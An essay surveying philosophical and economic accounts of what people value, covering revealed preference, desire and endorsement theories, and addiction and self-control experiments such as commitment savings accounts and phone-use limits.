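The difference between the two explanations matters if survey answers help predict prices, as Smith suggests they might, because the explanations then make different predictions. Gul and Pesendorfer could dismiss the difference only if both explanations predicted the same prices. The economist Barkley Rosser added in the comments that surveys of currency traders in the late 1980s had given clear evidence against changing attitudes to risk as the explanation. This seems a good reason to allow evidence other than choices. In *How mindless is standard economics really?*, Schipper (2009) goes further, arguing that standard economics already relies on such evidence because no choice procedure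 can reveal certain parts of its content.

Smith also doubts that choices give a neutral measure of welfare, because someone has to make a moral decision about whether to add up everyone's utility, look only at the worst-off person, or do something else. As a commenter noted, this objection only partly applies to Gul and Pesendorfer, who were defending a way to judge one person's welfare, not a way to combine many people's. Even for one person, though, the axioms don't imply that whatever someone consistently chooses is good for them, since an addict's purchases can also satisfy the axioms. Smith granted that, as of 2015, he could hardly think of a case where neuroscience had helped economics.

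Philosophers have mostly attacked a stronger claim, that preferences in economics simply are patterns of choice. A standard objection is that choices reveal preferences only together with beliefs, since someone may eat wasabi thinking it is avocado. Thoma (2020) concedes in *In defence of revealed preference theory* that economists have to know what people believe about their options. She calls this a limited mentalism and argues that once economists have described the options as the chooser sees them, a preference can still be a pattern of choices among them.

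Another objection is that "she chose tea because she prefers tea" explains nothing if preferring tea just means choosing it. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that an explanation can work by unifying many separate facts under a few patterns, without naming a cause of each. On this view, her preference for tea explains one choice of tea by connecting it with hundreds of others.

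In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, Hausman (2023) still calls revealed preference theory “completely untenable”. Hausman takes a preference to be a person's judgement that one option is better than another, all things considered. Beck also treats preferences as inner states and supports this with Thoma's example of a woman who drinks coffee for the taste, except before important meetings, when she drinks tea to keep calm. If economists see her only on days without meetings, a utility function that always ranks coffee above tea fits everything she has done but is wrong about whatever in her produces the choices. That is a problem for anyone who equates preferences with recorded choices. A defender of the theory who also counts what she would choose on the day of a meeting can reject the function too, without any view about what goes on in her head.

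### The last apple

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, criticised the theory from the 1970s on. In his best-known example, from *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), a dinner guest would like an apple but politely goes without because only one is left in the basket. If the basket were full, she would take one, even though she could still go without. Her choices break the weak axiom, but few people would call her confused.

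Sen thinks the mistake lies in treating choices like statements. Two statements can contradict each other whatever their author had in mind, but whether two choices conflict depends on what the person is trying to do. Suppose a guest takes a 100-gram slice of cake when the only other slice weighs 150 grams, but takes the 150-gram slice when a 200-gram slice is added. This looks inconsistent until she explains that she wants as much cake as she can get without taking the biggest piece. Conversely, someone who always takes the smallest slice passes every test of consistency, but if he is trying to get as much cake as possible, he fails each time.

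People can also learn something from the options they are offered. In another of Sen's cases, a person accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would have gone home if the acquaintance had offered a choice of tea or cocaine. The extra option would have changed their opinion of the host, even though they liked tea just as much.

### Redescribing the options

The obvious reply is that the guest never faced the same option twice. "Taking the last apple" and "taking an apple and leaving some for others" are different options, and she prefers taking nothing to taking the last apple, but prefers taking an apple to taking nothing when some will be left for others. Described this way, her choices are consistent. The same reply treats tea with a respectable host and tea with a drug dealer as different options.

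Without limits, though, this reply would make any shopper's choices count as consistent. The shopper who bought (2,3) and then (3,2) could say that beans in a week when they are expensive are a different good from beans in a week when they are cheap. No bundle would then come up twice, so no purchase could conflict with another, just as no behaviour can count as suboptimal if we assign the highest utility to whatever history occurred.

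Thoma tries to limit how options can be described with two conditions, which Beck quotes. First, the description of an option has to agree with what the person believes about it, as long as those beliefs are consistent. Second, it has to include any feature the person notices that affects their choices, meaning that in some situation they would choose differently if they believed the feature was absent. The description would therefore include the fact that an apple is the last one, but presumably not the colour of the basket. Economists can apply both conditions without asking why the guest avoids the last apple.

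Beck replies that the obvious reason some features change a person's choices and others don't is that the person cares about the ones that do, so anyone who sorts features this way is using information about motives without calling it that. This is largely right, but it may not weaken Thoma's position much. We can find out that it matters to the guest whether an apple is the last one by offering her baskets with one apple and with several and watching what she does, so the evidence still comes from choices and beliefs.

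The second condition has a different weakness. Read literally, it seems to excuse the shopper as well. Both bundles were affordable in both weeks, and the shopper chose differently when the prices changed, so the prices affected the choice and belong in the description. Most economists would leave them out, because they assume that people want rice and beans for eating and don't care about prices as such. That assumption is reasonable for staple foods but would be wrong for someone who buys a watch because it is expensive.

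If economists redescribe choices in this way, a list of purchases is no longer enough to tell whether someone is consistent. They also need a view of what the person might care about, which is close to what Sen said they needed from the start. The test can still be failed, because "She doesn't take the last one" also predicts that the guest will leave the last pear and the last free chair, and she might take both.

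### Choosing from what is on offer

Revealed preference can separate a person's aims from side effects such as waste heat more easily than the steering account can, because its data include the alternatives the person could have chosen. A shopper produces waste heat whichever bundle they buy, so no choice of bundle reveals a preference for it.

The same feature limits what choices can reveal. In an example from Oxford University Press (2025), a captor offers a prisoner root beer or a cocktail mixer for pressing a lever. An observer from Mars would see something very like a caged rat that prefers root beer. The preference is real, but the prisoner most wants to get out, and no position of the lever offers that. Someone applying the steering account would look for other evidence, such as whether the prisoner tests the door, saves up food or befriends a guard. Those are also choices, and an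 economist who knew the prisoner had them could record them. But the prisoner makes them to change what will be on offer later, whereas the standard theory of demand takes each budget as given.

*Private and Public Preferences* (1990) describes a similar gap in politics. Someone who joins a riot against the government shows that they would rather riot than stay at home. They may not want a new government, since they could have joined because staying out of the riot might be dangerous. They were choosing only whether to take part, because one person could not choose whether the government changed.

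## Values as desires

Whether the rioter wants a new government depends partly on what they think the riot will achieve. A rioter who expects a big enough crowd to bring the government down probably wants it to fall, while one who expects the government to survive may only want to be safe. Both do the same thing, but on the desire account their values differ because their wants differ. An observer can't work out what each rioter wants from their behaviour without knowing what they believe.

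On the most widely held theory, a desire is a disposition to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) explains this theory by building on the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's remark that the "primitive sign of wanting" is trying to get. The theory requires only a disposition, because people often want things they aren't trying to get. Janet may crave a yellow mango but not enough to go to the shop, although she would get one if it were easier. The theory doesn't require any particular feeling. Pettit's *Desire* (1998) notes that it defines desire by its role, together with belief, in producing action.

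Robert Stalnaker's 1984 definition of desire makes the role of belief explicit: to desire P is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring about P if one's beliefs were true. This wording is from Atheist Ethicist's *On Desire 2018. Part 02* (2018), which takes it from a paper by Graham Oddie.

### Acting on false beliefs

Suppose a patient drinks poison from a bottle that someone has mislabelled as medicine. She is steering toward death, even when there are obstacles. If the bottle isn't in its usual place, she looks for it, and if the cap sticks, she fetches pliers. Under Stalnaker's definition, what she wants depends on what her actions would bring about if the label were right. She would then recover, so she wants health. The steering account leaves out this conditional because it is based on what actually happens.

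A defender of the steering account could treat the patient like the fisher who casts nets in the wrong bay, by telling her what is in the bottle and watching her put it down. This test corrects her beliefs, whereas Stalnaker's definition keeps them fixed and considers what her actions would bring about if they were true. The two usually give the same answer, but they differ when a woman writes every week to her brother, not knowing that he has died. She would stop if someone told her, so her informed behaviour would not show what the letters were for. If her beliefs were true, the letters would reach him. It seems right to say that she wants to keep in touch with her brother, and Stalnaker's definition explains why.

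The definition needs to be revised to handle side effects. Suppose the real medicine causes nausea and the patient knows it. In a world where her beliefs are true, drinking it brings about both nausea and recovery, so the definition, read literally, implies that she wants to feel sick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version that avoids this, in which desiring something means being disposed to take *whatever* actions one believes are likely to bring it about. The patient wouldn't take a pill that only caused nausea, but she would consider another medicine, an operation or a month in bed if she thought it would cure her.

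### Tics, implants and spoiled milk

This version also excludes many tics. A woman with a stutter is disposed to stutter, but she doesn't look for ways to do it. Dennis Stampe's tennis player is harder to exclude. He believes that serving a certain way will make him double fault, and the thought makes him so nervous that he serves that way. Some philosophers reply that a desire must have the function of producing the action, and that beliefs about double faults don't have the function of making people double fault.

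Oddie objects to Stalnaker by imagining a demon who puts a chip in a man's brain. Whenever the man believes he can turn on a radio within reach, he turns it on. Stalnaker's definition seems to imply that he wants radios to be on, even if he sees no point in it. The stricter version may exclude him, since he wouldn't cross the room to reach a radio. But a more elaborate chip could make him buy radios, repair them and hide them from people who like quiet, and it is much less clear what he would then lack that desire requires.

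Oddie himself holds that to desire something is for it to appear good to you. This would explain why the man with the chip doesn't seem to value what he does, but it makes animals' desires harder to explain. Rats seem to want to get away from cats, but they probably don't represent anything as good.

The word "whatever" causes a different problem. In *Getting what you want*, Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019) describe Millie, who wants some milk with her biscuit. The only milk in the refrigerator is spoiled, so she leaves it there. She wants to drink milk, yet she isn't disposed to do whatever she believes would result in her drinking it.

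Grant and Phillips-Brown argue that Millie is not just speaking loosely when she says she wants milk. They compare her with Brigitte, who lives just outside Paris but tells people at a London party that she lives in Paris. Brigitte has to take it back if pressed. Millie doesn't, because she can want milk and also want fresh milk. Grant and Phillips-Brown conclude that some desires are for a thing to come about in a particular way, even when the words for them don't mention it. Similarly, a fisher may truly want a healthy fishery but be unwilling to get it by driving the other families out of the village. A short description of a value can be correct and still cover many outcomes that the person would do nothing to bring about.

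### Preferences as states of mind

In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, Hausman (2000) argued that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference. He thought its defenders had confused a reasonable demand for testable theories with a ban on mentioning unobservable states.

One reason Beck attributes to him, which the wasabi case also illustrates, is that choices reveal preferences only if we also know the person's beliefs. Someone who walks past a bakery they wrongly think is closed may still want bread.

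Hausman thinks the problem is especially clear in game theory, where each player's best move depends on what the others will do. Before turning down an offer, someone selling a house has to consider how much they would mind if the buyer walked away instead of offering more. The seller's preference between these outcomes affects what they do, but only the buyer can choose which one happens.

Dietrich and List (2016) argue in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* that even if economists decided to use only choices as evidence, preferences would still be more than patterns of choice. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. Similarly, choices can be evidence for a state of mind that causes them.

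Their main argument is that economists' best theories of decision-making all contain something that plays the role of preferences or beliefs. In any normal science, people provisionally treat what their best theories posit as real, as physicists do with electrons, unless they have independent reasons to doubt the theories. So if economics is a normal science, economists should treat preferences and beliefs as real too.

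The weak point is the exception for independent doubts. Most people's choices are at least somewhat inconsistent, as the experiment on Dutch households found, so nobody seems to have exactly the ranking that the theory describes. Dietrich and List reply that a theory can simplify a real mental state just as a physical model simplifies a real planet. Their reply is a good reason to think that people have something like preferences, but not that these form a complete ranking of outcomes.

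They also think the difference matters in practice. Sen's polite dinner guest might have complicated preferences about apples in particular settings, or might be following a rule of politeness. Both explanations can fit every choice the guest has made so far. But if asked, a guest who was following a rule would probably describe those choices differently from one who had such preferences, and the two explanations may lead to different predictions about other dinners.

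### Separating belief from desire

Thoma replied to the problem of belief by arguing that economists can describe the options as the chooser sees them. This works in the bakery example if the economists already know that the passer-by thinks the bakery is closed. But an observer often has to infer both the beliefs and the desires from the same choice.

Suppose three people each take an umbrella to work. For all of them, carrying it is a nuisance with a badness of 1, and it keeps them completely dry if it rains. Each should take it if their estimate of the chance of rain, multiplied by the badness of getting soaked, is more than 1.

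| Person | Estimated chance of rain | Cost of getting soaked | Expected cost of leaving the umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20 | 2 |
| B | 50% | 4 | 2 |
| C | 80% | 2.5 | 2 |

A hates getting wet but thinks rain is unlikely, while C doesn't mind getting wet much but thinks rain is very likely. An observer who sees only that someone is carrying an umbrella can't tell whether that person is A or C.

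A bet might distinguish A from C. Suppose a ticket costs £3 and pays £10 if it rains. A thinks the chance of rain is 10%, so A values the ticket at £1 and refuses it. C thinks the chance is 80%, so C values it at £8 and buys it. But this assumes that money matters equally to them on wet and dry days. Imagine a fourth person, D, who agrees with A about the chance of rain and shares C's values, except that everything that happens on a wet day matters 36 times as much to D. D therefore gives wet days a weight of 0.1 × 36 = 3.6 and dry days a weight of 0.9. C gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Both ratios are 4 to 1, so C and D will make the same choice about every umbrella and every bet on the rain.

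Economists rule out people like D by assumption. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008) considers someone who accepts a lower payoff to bet that a coin will land differently from its recent flips. She might like betting on change. But on the "painfully reasonable" assumption that money is worth the same to her however the coin lands, she is making a mistake, probably because she thinks the other side has become more likely. That explanation is simpler and also helps make sense of her other behaviour.

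The philosopher David Lewis's *Radical Interpretation* (1974) asks how far such assumptions could take an observer who knew all the physical facts about a man called Karl and wanted to work out what he believes and desires. These facts include the masses and charges of his particles, his physical history, and what causes what inside him. Lewis proposed several constraints on the answer. One is that Karl's beliefs and desires should make his behaviour rational, a constraint that all four people with umbrellas satisfy. Another, a principle of charity, is that Karl should believe and want roughly what we would in his place, given the life he has led.

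Charity does help choose between them. If Karl has just read a forecast that gives an 80% chance of rain, he is probably like C. If the sky has been clear all week and he caught pneumonia the last time he got soaked, he is probably like A. He is very unlikely to be like D, since hardly anything in an ordinary life would make a wet Tuesday matter 36 times as much as a dry one.

The principle works less well for unusual people, who may really want things an interpreter would find strange. It also has to allow for ordinary mistakes. Otherwise, an interpreter who would never think a coin was due to land heads might conclude that the gambler has an odd taste rather than a false belief. The interpreter therefore needs some idea of how people tend to go wrong, and an impossibility theorem on biased agents suggests that preferring simple explanations is not enough to provide one.

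### Wanting, liking and the brain

In *What's the Relationship Between "Human Values" and the Brain's Reward System?*, Byrnes calls the question about wants the easier one because wants are a matter of brain algorithms. By intervening on the brain, researchers can learn things about wants that they couldn't learn from choices. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) draws on work by the neuroscientist Kent Berridge, who separated *wanting* from *liking*. Liking is close to how good something tastes, and wanting is close to appetite or craving. Some interventions suppress one without affecting the other. For example, rats without a working dopamine reward system can still enjoy tastes.

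Rats normally dislike and avoid very salty food. When they are short of salt, they start to want it even before they have tasted it in that state and found that they now like it. Their wanting therefore can't just be a memory of past enjoyment.

In people, the distinction could explain how a smoker can crave cigarettes he no longer enjoys. Sotala suspects that liking matters more for human values, because wanting something without liking it resembles a compulsion, but he calls this a preliminary conjecture. There are obvious counterexamples, such as a father who gets up at three in the morning to feed his baby. He may neither crave nor enjoy doing so, but he certainly wants the baby to be fed. The example also shows that craving is much narrower than desire in Stalnaker's sense.

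Evidence about the brain doesn't settle what a desire is. The philosophers Carolyn Morillo and Timothy Schroeder agree that the dopamine reward system causes both action and pleasure. Morillo argues that pleasure is the release of dopamine by this system, and that desires are episodes of pleasure. Schroeder thinks pleasure is only one of the system's effects, and that to desire something is to use a representation of it to drive learning from rewards. Some drugs cause pleasure without acting on this system, which supports Schroeder's account of pleasure but doesn't show that desire is a kind of learning. On Schroeder's view, even a creature that could never move or feel might have desires if it could represent things and learn in the right way. On Stalnaker's definition, which requires a disposition to act, it would have none.

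So the supposedly easier question also involves some philosophy, and it is difficult in practice too. Pope pointed out in the same thread that the brain assembles a new configuration of circuits for each input, so it is hard to say what any particular circuit is trying to do. Byrnes's comparison still seems right, since considered answers raise all of these problems and add others.

### What evolution favoured and what people want

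Animals can't observe how their actions affect their lifetime reproductive success, so they can't learn to maximise it directly. Sotala explains that evolution instead favours internal rewards that led to more descendants in ancestral environments. He uses a model by Singh and colleagues, in which the best reward function is the one that gives agents the highest expected fitness across a given range of environments. If the environment changes, the same rewards may no longer serve reproduction.

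Contraception is a change of this kind. It lets people have sex without having children, though they want sex partly because it used to lead to children. Suppose a couple rely on the pill, but the pharmacy has given them dummy pills by mistake. They may well have a baby, but they wouldn't if their beliefs were true, so on Stalnaker's definition they weren't trying to have one. Their distant ancestors might have had ten children while wanting only sex, or might have wanted the children too, and the number of descendants doesn't show which.

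Other people do want children. Some couples go through years of fertility treatment, and people who adopt want to raise a child who doesn't carry their genes. The desire account treats reproduction as a value only for these people.

People's wants can also differ from the rewards that helped form them. *Wireheading* means stimulating the brain's reward circuitry directly, and most people dislike the idea even though it would produce far more reward than anything else they could do. Pope explains that wireheading would take control away from the values that past rewards have formed. Another commenter objected that people might refuse in order to protect their future pleasure, because wireheading would leave them vulnerable. Someone replied by imagining an AI that wireheaded people and guaranteed them a very high total of future pleasure, and said this still didn't look like a success. If most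 people would refuse that offer too, then reward isn't all they want.

### When desires conflict

The brother who never manages to quit smoking wants both to smoke and to stop. Both desires fit the definition, since he would act on either if he didn't have the other. The desire account can therefore describe his situation accurately, but it doesn't determine which he values more. If he values more whichever desire he acts on, then he values smoking more, just as on the steering account.

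The desire an agent acts on is not always a good guide to its values, though. Sotala describes a task in which young children point at a tray with five treats or a tray with two, and get the treats on the other tray. Three-year-olds often point at the five, although they understand the rule. In a world where their beliefs are true, this gets them two treats, so Stalnaker's definition seems to imply that they want fewer. It is much more likely that they want more and can't stop themselves from pointing at the larger number.

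Adults also have desires they disown. An addict, for example, may want a drug and wish he didn't. Lukas Gloor gave a milder example in the LessWrong thread, a choice between a cosy weekend at home and a skiing trip. Someone may know which would make them happier and still be torn between comfort and an active life. If they decide to ski, they may start to see "warm and cozy" as "lazy and boring", and they feel they have chosen correctly once the choice seems to be their own. In Gloor's view, whether a desire such as wanting children is a bias or a basic value depends on the person's other motivations and on how they see themselves. If he is right, we couldn't work out what someone values just from a complete list of their desires and the strength of each.

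## Values as what people say or would endorse

Even if we knew every desire of the brother who never quits smoking, we wouldn't know which one he hopes to act on, but he could probably tell us. The endorsement account treats his answer as evidence of what he values. Its defenders then have to explain why his answer should count for more than his craving.

### Frankfurt's addicts

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), starts from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. Wanting a cigarette is a *first-order* desire, and wanting to be rid of the craving is a *second-order* desire. Frankfurt defines a person's *will* as the first-order desire that moves them to act. Someone who wants a particular desire to be their will has a *second-order volition*.

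Some second-order desires fall short of this. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and thinks he could help them more if he knew what their craving was like. He wants to want the drug but not to take it, and he may even take steps to prevent himself from doing so.

Frankfurt then compares three addicts who have the same physical dependence and all end up taking the drug. The *unwilling addict* hates his addiction and tries everything he can to overcome it. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants to act on the desire to refrain. The *wanton addict* may have the same conflicting desires, but he doesn't care which one he acts on. He can reason well about how to get the drug, but he never asks whether he wants to be someone who pursues it. The *willing addict* is delighted with his condition, and if his craving faded, he would try to restore it.

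An observer who only watched the addicts take the drug couldn't tell them apart. A defender of the steering account could distinguish the willing addict from the unwilling one by weakening the craving, since the willing addict would try to restore it and the unwilling addict would use the chance to stop. But Frankfurt thinks the unwilling addict differs from the others even when the addiction is at full strength. By siding with his desire not to take the drug, he makes that desire more truly his own. He can then meaningfully claim that the force that moves him to take the drug is not his, although the craving is literally one of his desires.

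In *What is it like to be an addict*, Flanagan describes telling himself, his loved ones and mental health professionals that he wanted not to use. He meant it, but he used again and again.

By Frankfurt's standard the two brothers agree about smoking, because each wants to act on his desire to stop, though only one has managed it. This assumes that neither has mixed feelings about quitting. Suppose the brother who still smokes also likes being the kind of man who shares a cigarette with his father, and wants to stay that way. Frankfurt allows for such conflicts among second-order desires. If the brother can't resolve his, he has no second-order volition about smoking, and we can't use Frankfurt's account to determine what he values.

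Frankfurt wanted to explain what makes someone a person and what it is to have free will, not to define values. He adds that second-order volitions needn't be moral and that people can form them capriciously. Identifying someone's values with the desires they want to act on goes beyond his account.

### Watson on wanting and valuing

If the brother's wish to be free of his craving is just another desire, it isn't obvious why it should outrank the craving. Watson (1975) raised this objection in *Free Agency*, arguing that second-order desires only add to the number of competing desires, and that someone could be as indifferent to which of them prevails as the wanton addict is to his cravings.

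Frankfurt had seen that desires about desires could form an endless series. He replied that a decisive commitment ends the series. Someone who wants without reservation to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work has decided that there is nothing further to ask. Watson finds this arbitrary. He also points out that if commitment is what matters, people can commit directly to a course of action, such as quitting, without a second level of desires. In his view, people usually begin by asking what is worth doing, and only then want the desire to do it to move them to act.

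Watson separates valuing something from desiring it. To value something is to judge it good, and he thinks such judgements can motivate people by themselves. Hunger, anger and craving produce desires that persist whatever the person thinks is good. For example, a squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet, even though he sees nothing good in doing so, not even a small good that other considerations outweigh.

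Watson defines people's values as the principles and ends that they would state, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as defining a good, fulfilling and defensible life. He admits that describing most people as having such a coherent plan is something of a fiction, but he thinks everyone has some long-term aims and principles that they are willing to defend.

The brothers then have the same values about smoking if both judge, all things considered, that they should stop. They differ in what moves them to act. A brother can sincerely judge that he ought to stop and still see something good in cigarettes that he would miss. Watson notes that people value some activities only because they have an appetite for them. Most of us, he says, would feel we had lost something if tasteless capsules kept us nourished and took away our hunger. He also says that people who have never craved tobacco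 can't understand the pleasure of it after a fine meal.

Watson doesn't take everything people say about right and wrong as a statement of their values. Someone taught as a child that divorce is always wicked may still feel guilty at the thought of it, but see no justification for staying married. Watson attributes this aversion to the person's upbringing rather than their values, even though they express it in moral language. A smoker who calls his habit disgusting could likewise be repeating what his parents said.

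Behaviour also limits what someone can credibly claim to value. Watson says that if an alleged value never inclined someone to act in suitable circumstances, that would be evidence they didn't hold it. The brother passes this test because he keeps trying to quit, but Watson would have reason to doubt him if he had talked about quitting for thirty years without once refusing a cigarette.

Identifying a cool moment is harder. Watson recognises that a desire can temporarily change what people think is worthwhile. A smoker might sincerely say that one more cigarette is a good idea and regret it an hour later. Watson trusts what people think before the desire takes hold and after it passes. But a heavy smoker may feel calmest just after a cigarette, when it is easiest to condemn smoking. His judgement then is free of craving, but he may underestimate how hard it will be to stop.

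*Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* objects that unless Watson can give good reasons for holding the values he calls rational, he has only moved the infinite regress from desires to values. Watson's partial answer is that people can disown some of their values only by relying on others, so nobody can step back from all of them at once and still have a point of view. This doesn't show that any particular value is justified, but it may be enough for an account of what someone values, because people can value things that aren't worth valuing.

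### Lewis's shorter formula

David Lewis tried to explain valuing without a special kind of judgement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis*, he followed Frankfurt in holding that to value something is to desire to desire it. Both brothers wish they wanted a life without cigarettes, so on this account both value such a life, even when one of them is about to smoke.

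Frankfurt's doctor is a problem for this formula. He wants to want the drug, so the formula seems to imply that he values it, which he plainly doesn't. The natural repair is to require that a person want the desire for its own sake, whereas the doctor wants his as a means of helping patients.

Watson and Lewis would also disagree about someone who judges that he should stop smoking but has no wish to change what he wants, perhaps because he is fond of his bad habits. Watson would say that he values quitting, while Lewis's formula implies that he doesn't. Watson's answer seems closer to how people ordinarily talk, but Lewis's has the advantage that an observer needs to look only for desires, which animals and people have anyway, and not also for a judgment that something is good.

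Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, uses this formula to define what is valuable as well as what someone values. On his account, something is a value exactly when people would tend to value it in ideal conditions, which are conditions of "full imaginative acquaintance". The brothers would have to vividly imagine the next thirty years both with smoking and without it, including the first bad week without it. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, quotes Lewis calling his view "subjectivism with bells and whistles". Lewis denies that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed, but he concedes that his theory comes uncomfortably close to implying this.

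### The reply from revealed preference

An economist may suspect that all three philosophers give too much weight to what addicts say. Saying that you want to quit requires no sacrifice, whereas smokers give up money and health to keep smoking. According to Stephen Kershnar's summary, Savulescu and Foddy argue in *A Liberal Account of Addiction* that addictive desires are just strong, ordinary appetites, and that we don't know whether an addict values anything more than satisfying them.

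The best-known version of this reply is *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), by the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy. They model an addict as someone who plans consistently to get as much as possible out of life over time. Each cigarette adds to a stock of past smoking. A larger stock makes the smoker worse off but also makes him want the next cigarette more. He knows this and takes it into account.

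Becker and Murphy compare smokers who say they want to stop but can't with single people who say they want to marry but can't. In their view, both mean they will make the change when they find a way to make its long-term benefits sufficiently outweigh its short-term drawbacks. Two brothers might therefore agree about how good it would be not to smoke, while one still smokes because he finds withdrawal much worse. He would be doing what is best for him by his own standards, and his regret would be like a shopper's regret about high prices.

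This explanation is attractive in one respect, because it doesn't treat addicts as helpless. Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction between compulsion and choice*, describe a long dispute between people who see addiction as a brain disease that removes control and people who see it as ordinary choice, still subject to self-control. Becker and Murphy are firmly in the second group. Frankfurt and Watson don't need to join the first, though, because a smoker can act against his values through either weakness of will or compulsion. Watson admits that his distinction between valuing and desiring doesn't separate the two.

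Becker and Murphy's theory also predicts that smokers look ahead, so news that cigarettes will become more expensive should make them smoke less before the price changes. Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi tested this in *Is Addiction "Rational"?* (2001), using monthly data from around increases in American state cigarette taxes that legislators had passed but that hadn't yet taken effect. They concluded that smokers do look ahead, but showed that this also fits a theory in which people look ahead and still give the present too much weight by their own standards.

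### Paying to be stopped

Economists call this extra weight *present bias*. Suppose a cigarette gives 5 units of pleasure now and does 8 units of harm later, and a smoker counts everything in the future at half its value. Today's cigarette is then worth 5 − 4 = 1 to him, so he smokes it. But the pleasure of tomorrow's cigarette is also in the future, so today he counts it as 2.5 and the harm as 4, a net loss of 1.5. He would give up as much as 1.5 units of pleasure now to have someone stop him tomorrow. If nobody does, he will smoke, because the pleasure will then be immediate and he will count it as 5 again.

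The table compares him with a smoker who has no bias and for whom a cigarette does less harm. All the numbers are illustrative.

| | Smoker with present bias | Smoker without it |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure of a cigarette | 5 | 5 |
| Later harm | 8 | 4 |
| Value today of smoking today | 5 − 4 = 1 | 5 − 4 = 1 |
| Value today of smoking tomorrow | 2.5 − 4 = −1.5 | 5 − 4 = 1 |
| Most he would pay today to be stopped tomorrow | 1.5 | 0 |

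Both men smoke every day, so their cigarette purchases could be identical. But they make different choices about tomorrow, and those choices are also behaviour. The revealed-preference theorist can therefore take the biased smoker's complaint seriously without relying on anything he says.

Gruber and Kőszegi show that a government would have reason to treat the two men differently. If smokers have no bias, taxes should cover only the harm that smoking does to other people. If they are biased, there is a case for a much higher tax that also covers the harm they do to themselves. In the example, a tax of 4 would make today's cigarette worth −3 to the biased smoker (5 − 4 − 4), the same as if he counted its harm in full (5 − 8). But the tax would also stop the unbiased smoker from smoking, and he would lose something he had good reason to want.

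*Intertemporal bargaining in habit* (2017) uses a related idea, hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses value steeply over a short delay and more gently after that. On its account, the importance people attach to the far future competes with rewards they can have now and is prone to collapse. This would explain why the brother's resolution can be sincere and still not last until the evening.

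Some people will risk their own money to stop themselves from smoking. Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman tested this in the Philippines (*Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, 2010). A bank offered randomly chosen smokers a savings account where they could deposit money for six months. Those who opened one then took a urine test for nicotine, and their money was returned if they passed and given to charity if they failed.

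About 11% of the smokers who received the offer accepted it. Smokers who received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than a control group, and the effect persisted in surprise tests after a year. If the offer affected only the people who signed up, it raised their chance of passing by roughly 27 percentage points (3 / 0.11).

The difference between the groups suggests that the threat of losing money, which the smokers had chosen to face, changed what some of them did. Becker and Murphy's smoker has no reason to choose such a threat, because a penalty can only make his options worse. The sign-ups alone would prove little, since a smoker who was sure he was about to quit could sign up and lose nothing.

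It is much less clear what the other 89% valued. Some may have been content to smoke. But a biased smoker who wrongly expects to resist tomorrow would also pay nothing to be stopped, and one who is aware of his bias might refuse because he expects to fail and lose his deposit. So refusing a contract like this is weak evidence that someone doesn't want to quit.

In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song found a greater demand for self-control in an experiment with about 2,000 American adults who installed an app that tracked their phone use. Some participants could earn $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use of social media and a few other apps over three weeks. They cut 56 minutes a day and kept using their phones less after the payments stopped, which suggests that their earlier use was partly habit.

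Other participants could set daily limits on their own use, which took effect the next day. Nobody paid them to do so, and most set limits that were low enough to constrain them. Over twelve weeks their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or about 16%. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. That figure depends on their model of habits and temptation, but the effect of the limits is easier to interpret. Someone who wanted to scroll exactly as much as they did would have had little use for a limit. (Whether people would also prefer their friends to use these apps less is a separate question, about collective traps.)

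These experiments support the endorsement account against the view that people who say they want to change don't mean it. They also support revealed preference, since the best evidence came from giving people more choices. The two approaches still differ on why the choice the smoker makes today for tomorrow should take precedence over the one he makes tomorrow.

### Looking for the error-free chooser

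B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to handle a person's conflicting choices in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009) without deciding which choice is right. They treat the circumstances of a choice, such as its timing, as separate from the options. One option counts as better for someone than another only if they never choose the second when the first is available. If the choice changes with the circumstances, the rule doesn't rank the options.

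The biased smoker shows how much the rule leaves open. Suppose the pleasure of a cigarette stays at 5 while the later harm varies. In the moment he counts only half the harm, so he smokes if the harm is below 10. A day ahead he halves the pleasure too, to 2.5, so he chooses to smoke only if the harm is below 5. His two choices agree when the harm is below 5, where the rule ranks smoking higher, and when it is above 10, where the rule ranks abstaining higher. Between 5 and 10 his choices conflict. The harm in the example was 8, so the rule gives no verdict on whether he is better off smoking.

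Bernheim and Rangel allow economists to narrow the gap by setting aside choices that people made by mistake, for example because they misunderstood their options. They accept evidence of such mistakes from psychology and neuroscience. If a craving makes smokers misjudge how much they will enjoy a cigarette, economists have a case for ignoring what smokers choose during the craving and relying on what they choose a day ahead.

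In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticise the idea behind correcting people's preferences for mistakes. They argue that many behavioural economists treat a person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell that distorts its choices, and then try to work out what that agent would choose without that distortion. But psychology, they say, gives no reason to think that such an agent exists, or that someone who made no mistakes would have one consistent set of preferences.

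A cafeteria illustrates their argument. People there tend to take whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of the counter. A customer with perfect information, unlimited attention and complete self-control may still want cake when she sees the cake first and fruit when she sees the fruit first. Neither choice is a mistake, so correcting her mistakes won't reveal which she really prefers.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to find the brother's values by imagining him without his craving. Without it he wouldn't smoke, but he wouldn't need to quit either, and it isn't obvious that the actual brother values being indifferent to tobacco. Watson's remarks about food generalize the problem. If we remove a person's hunger as a source of distortion, we also remove much of what made dinner valuable to them.

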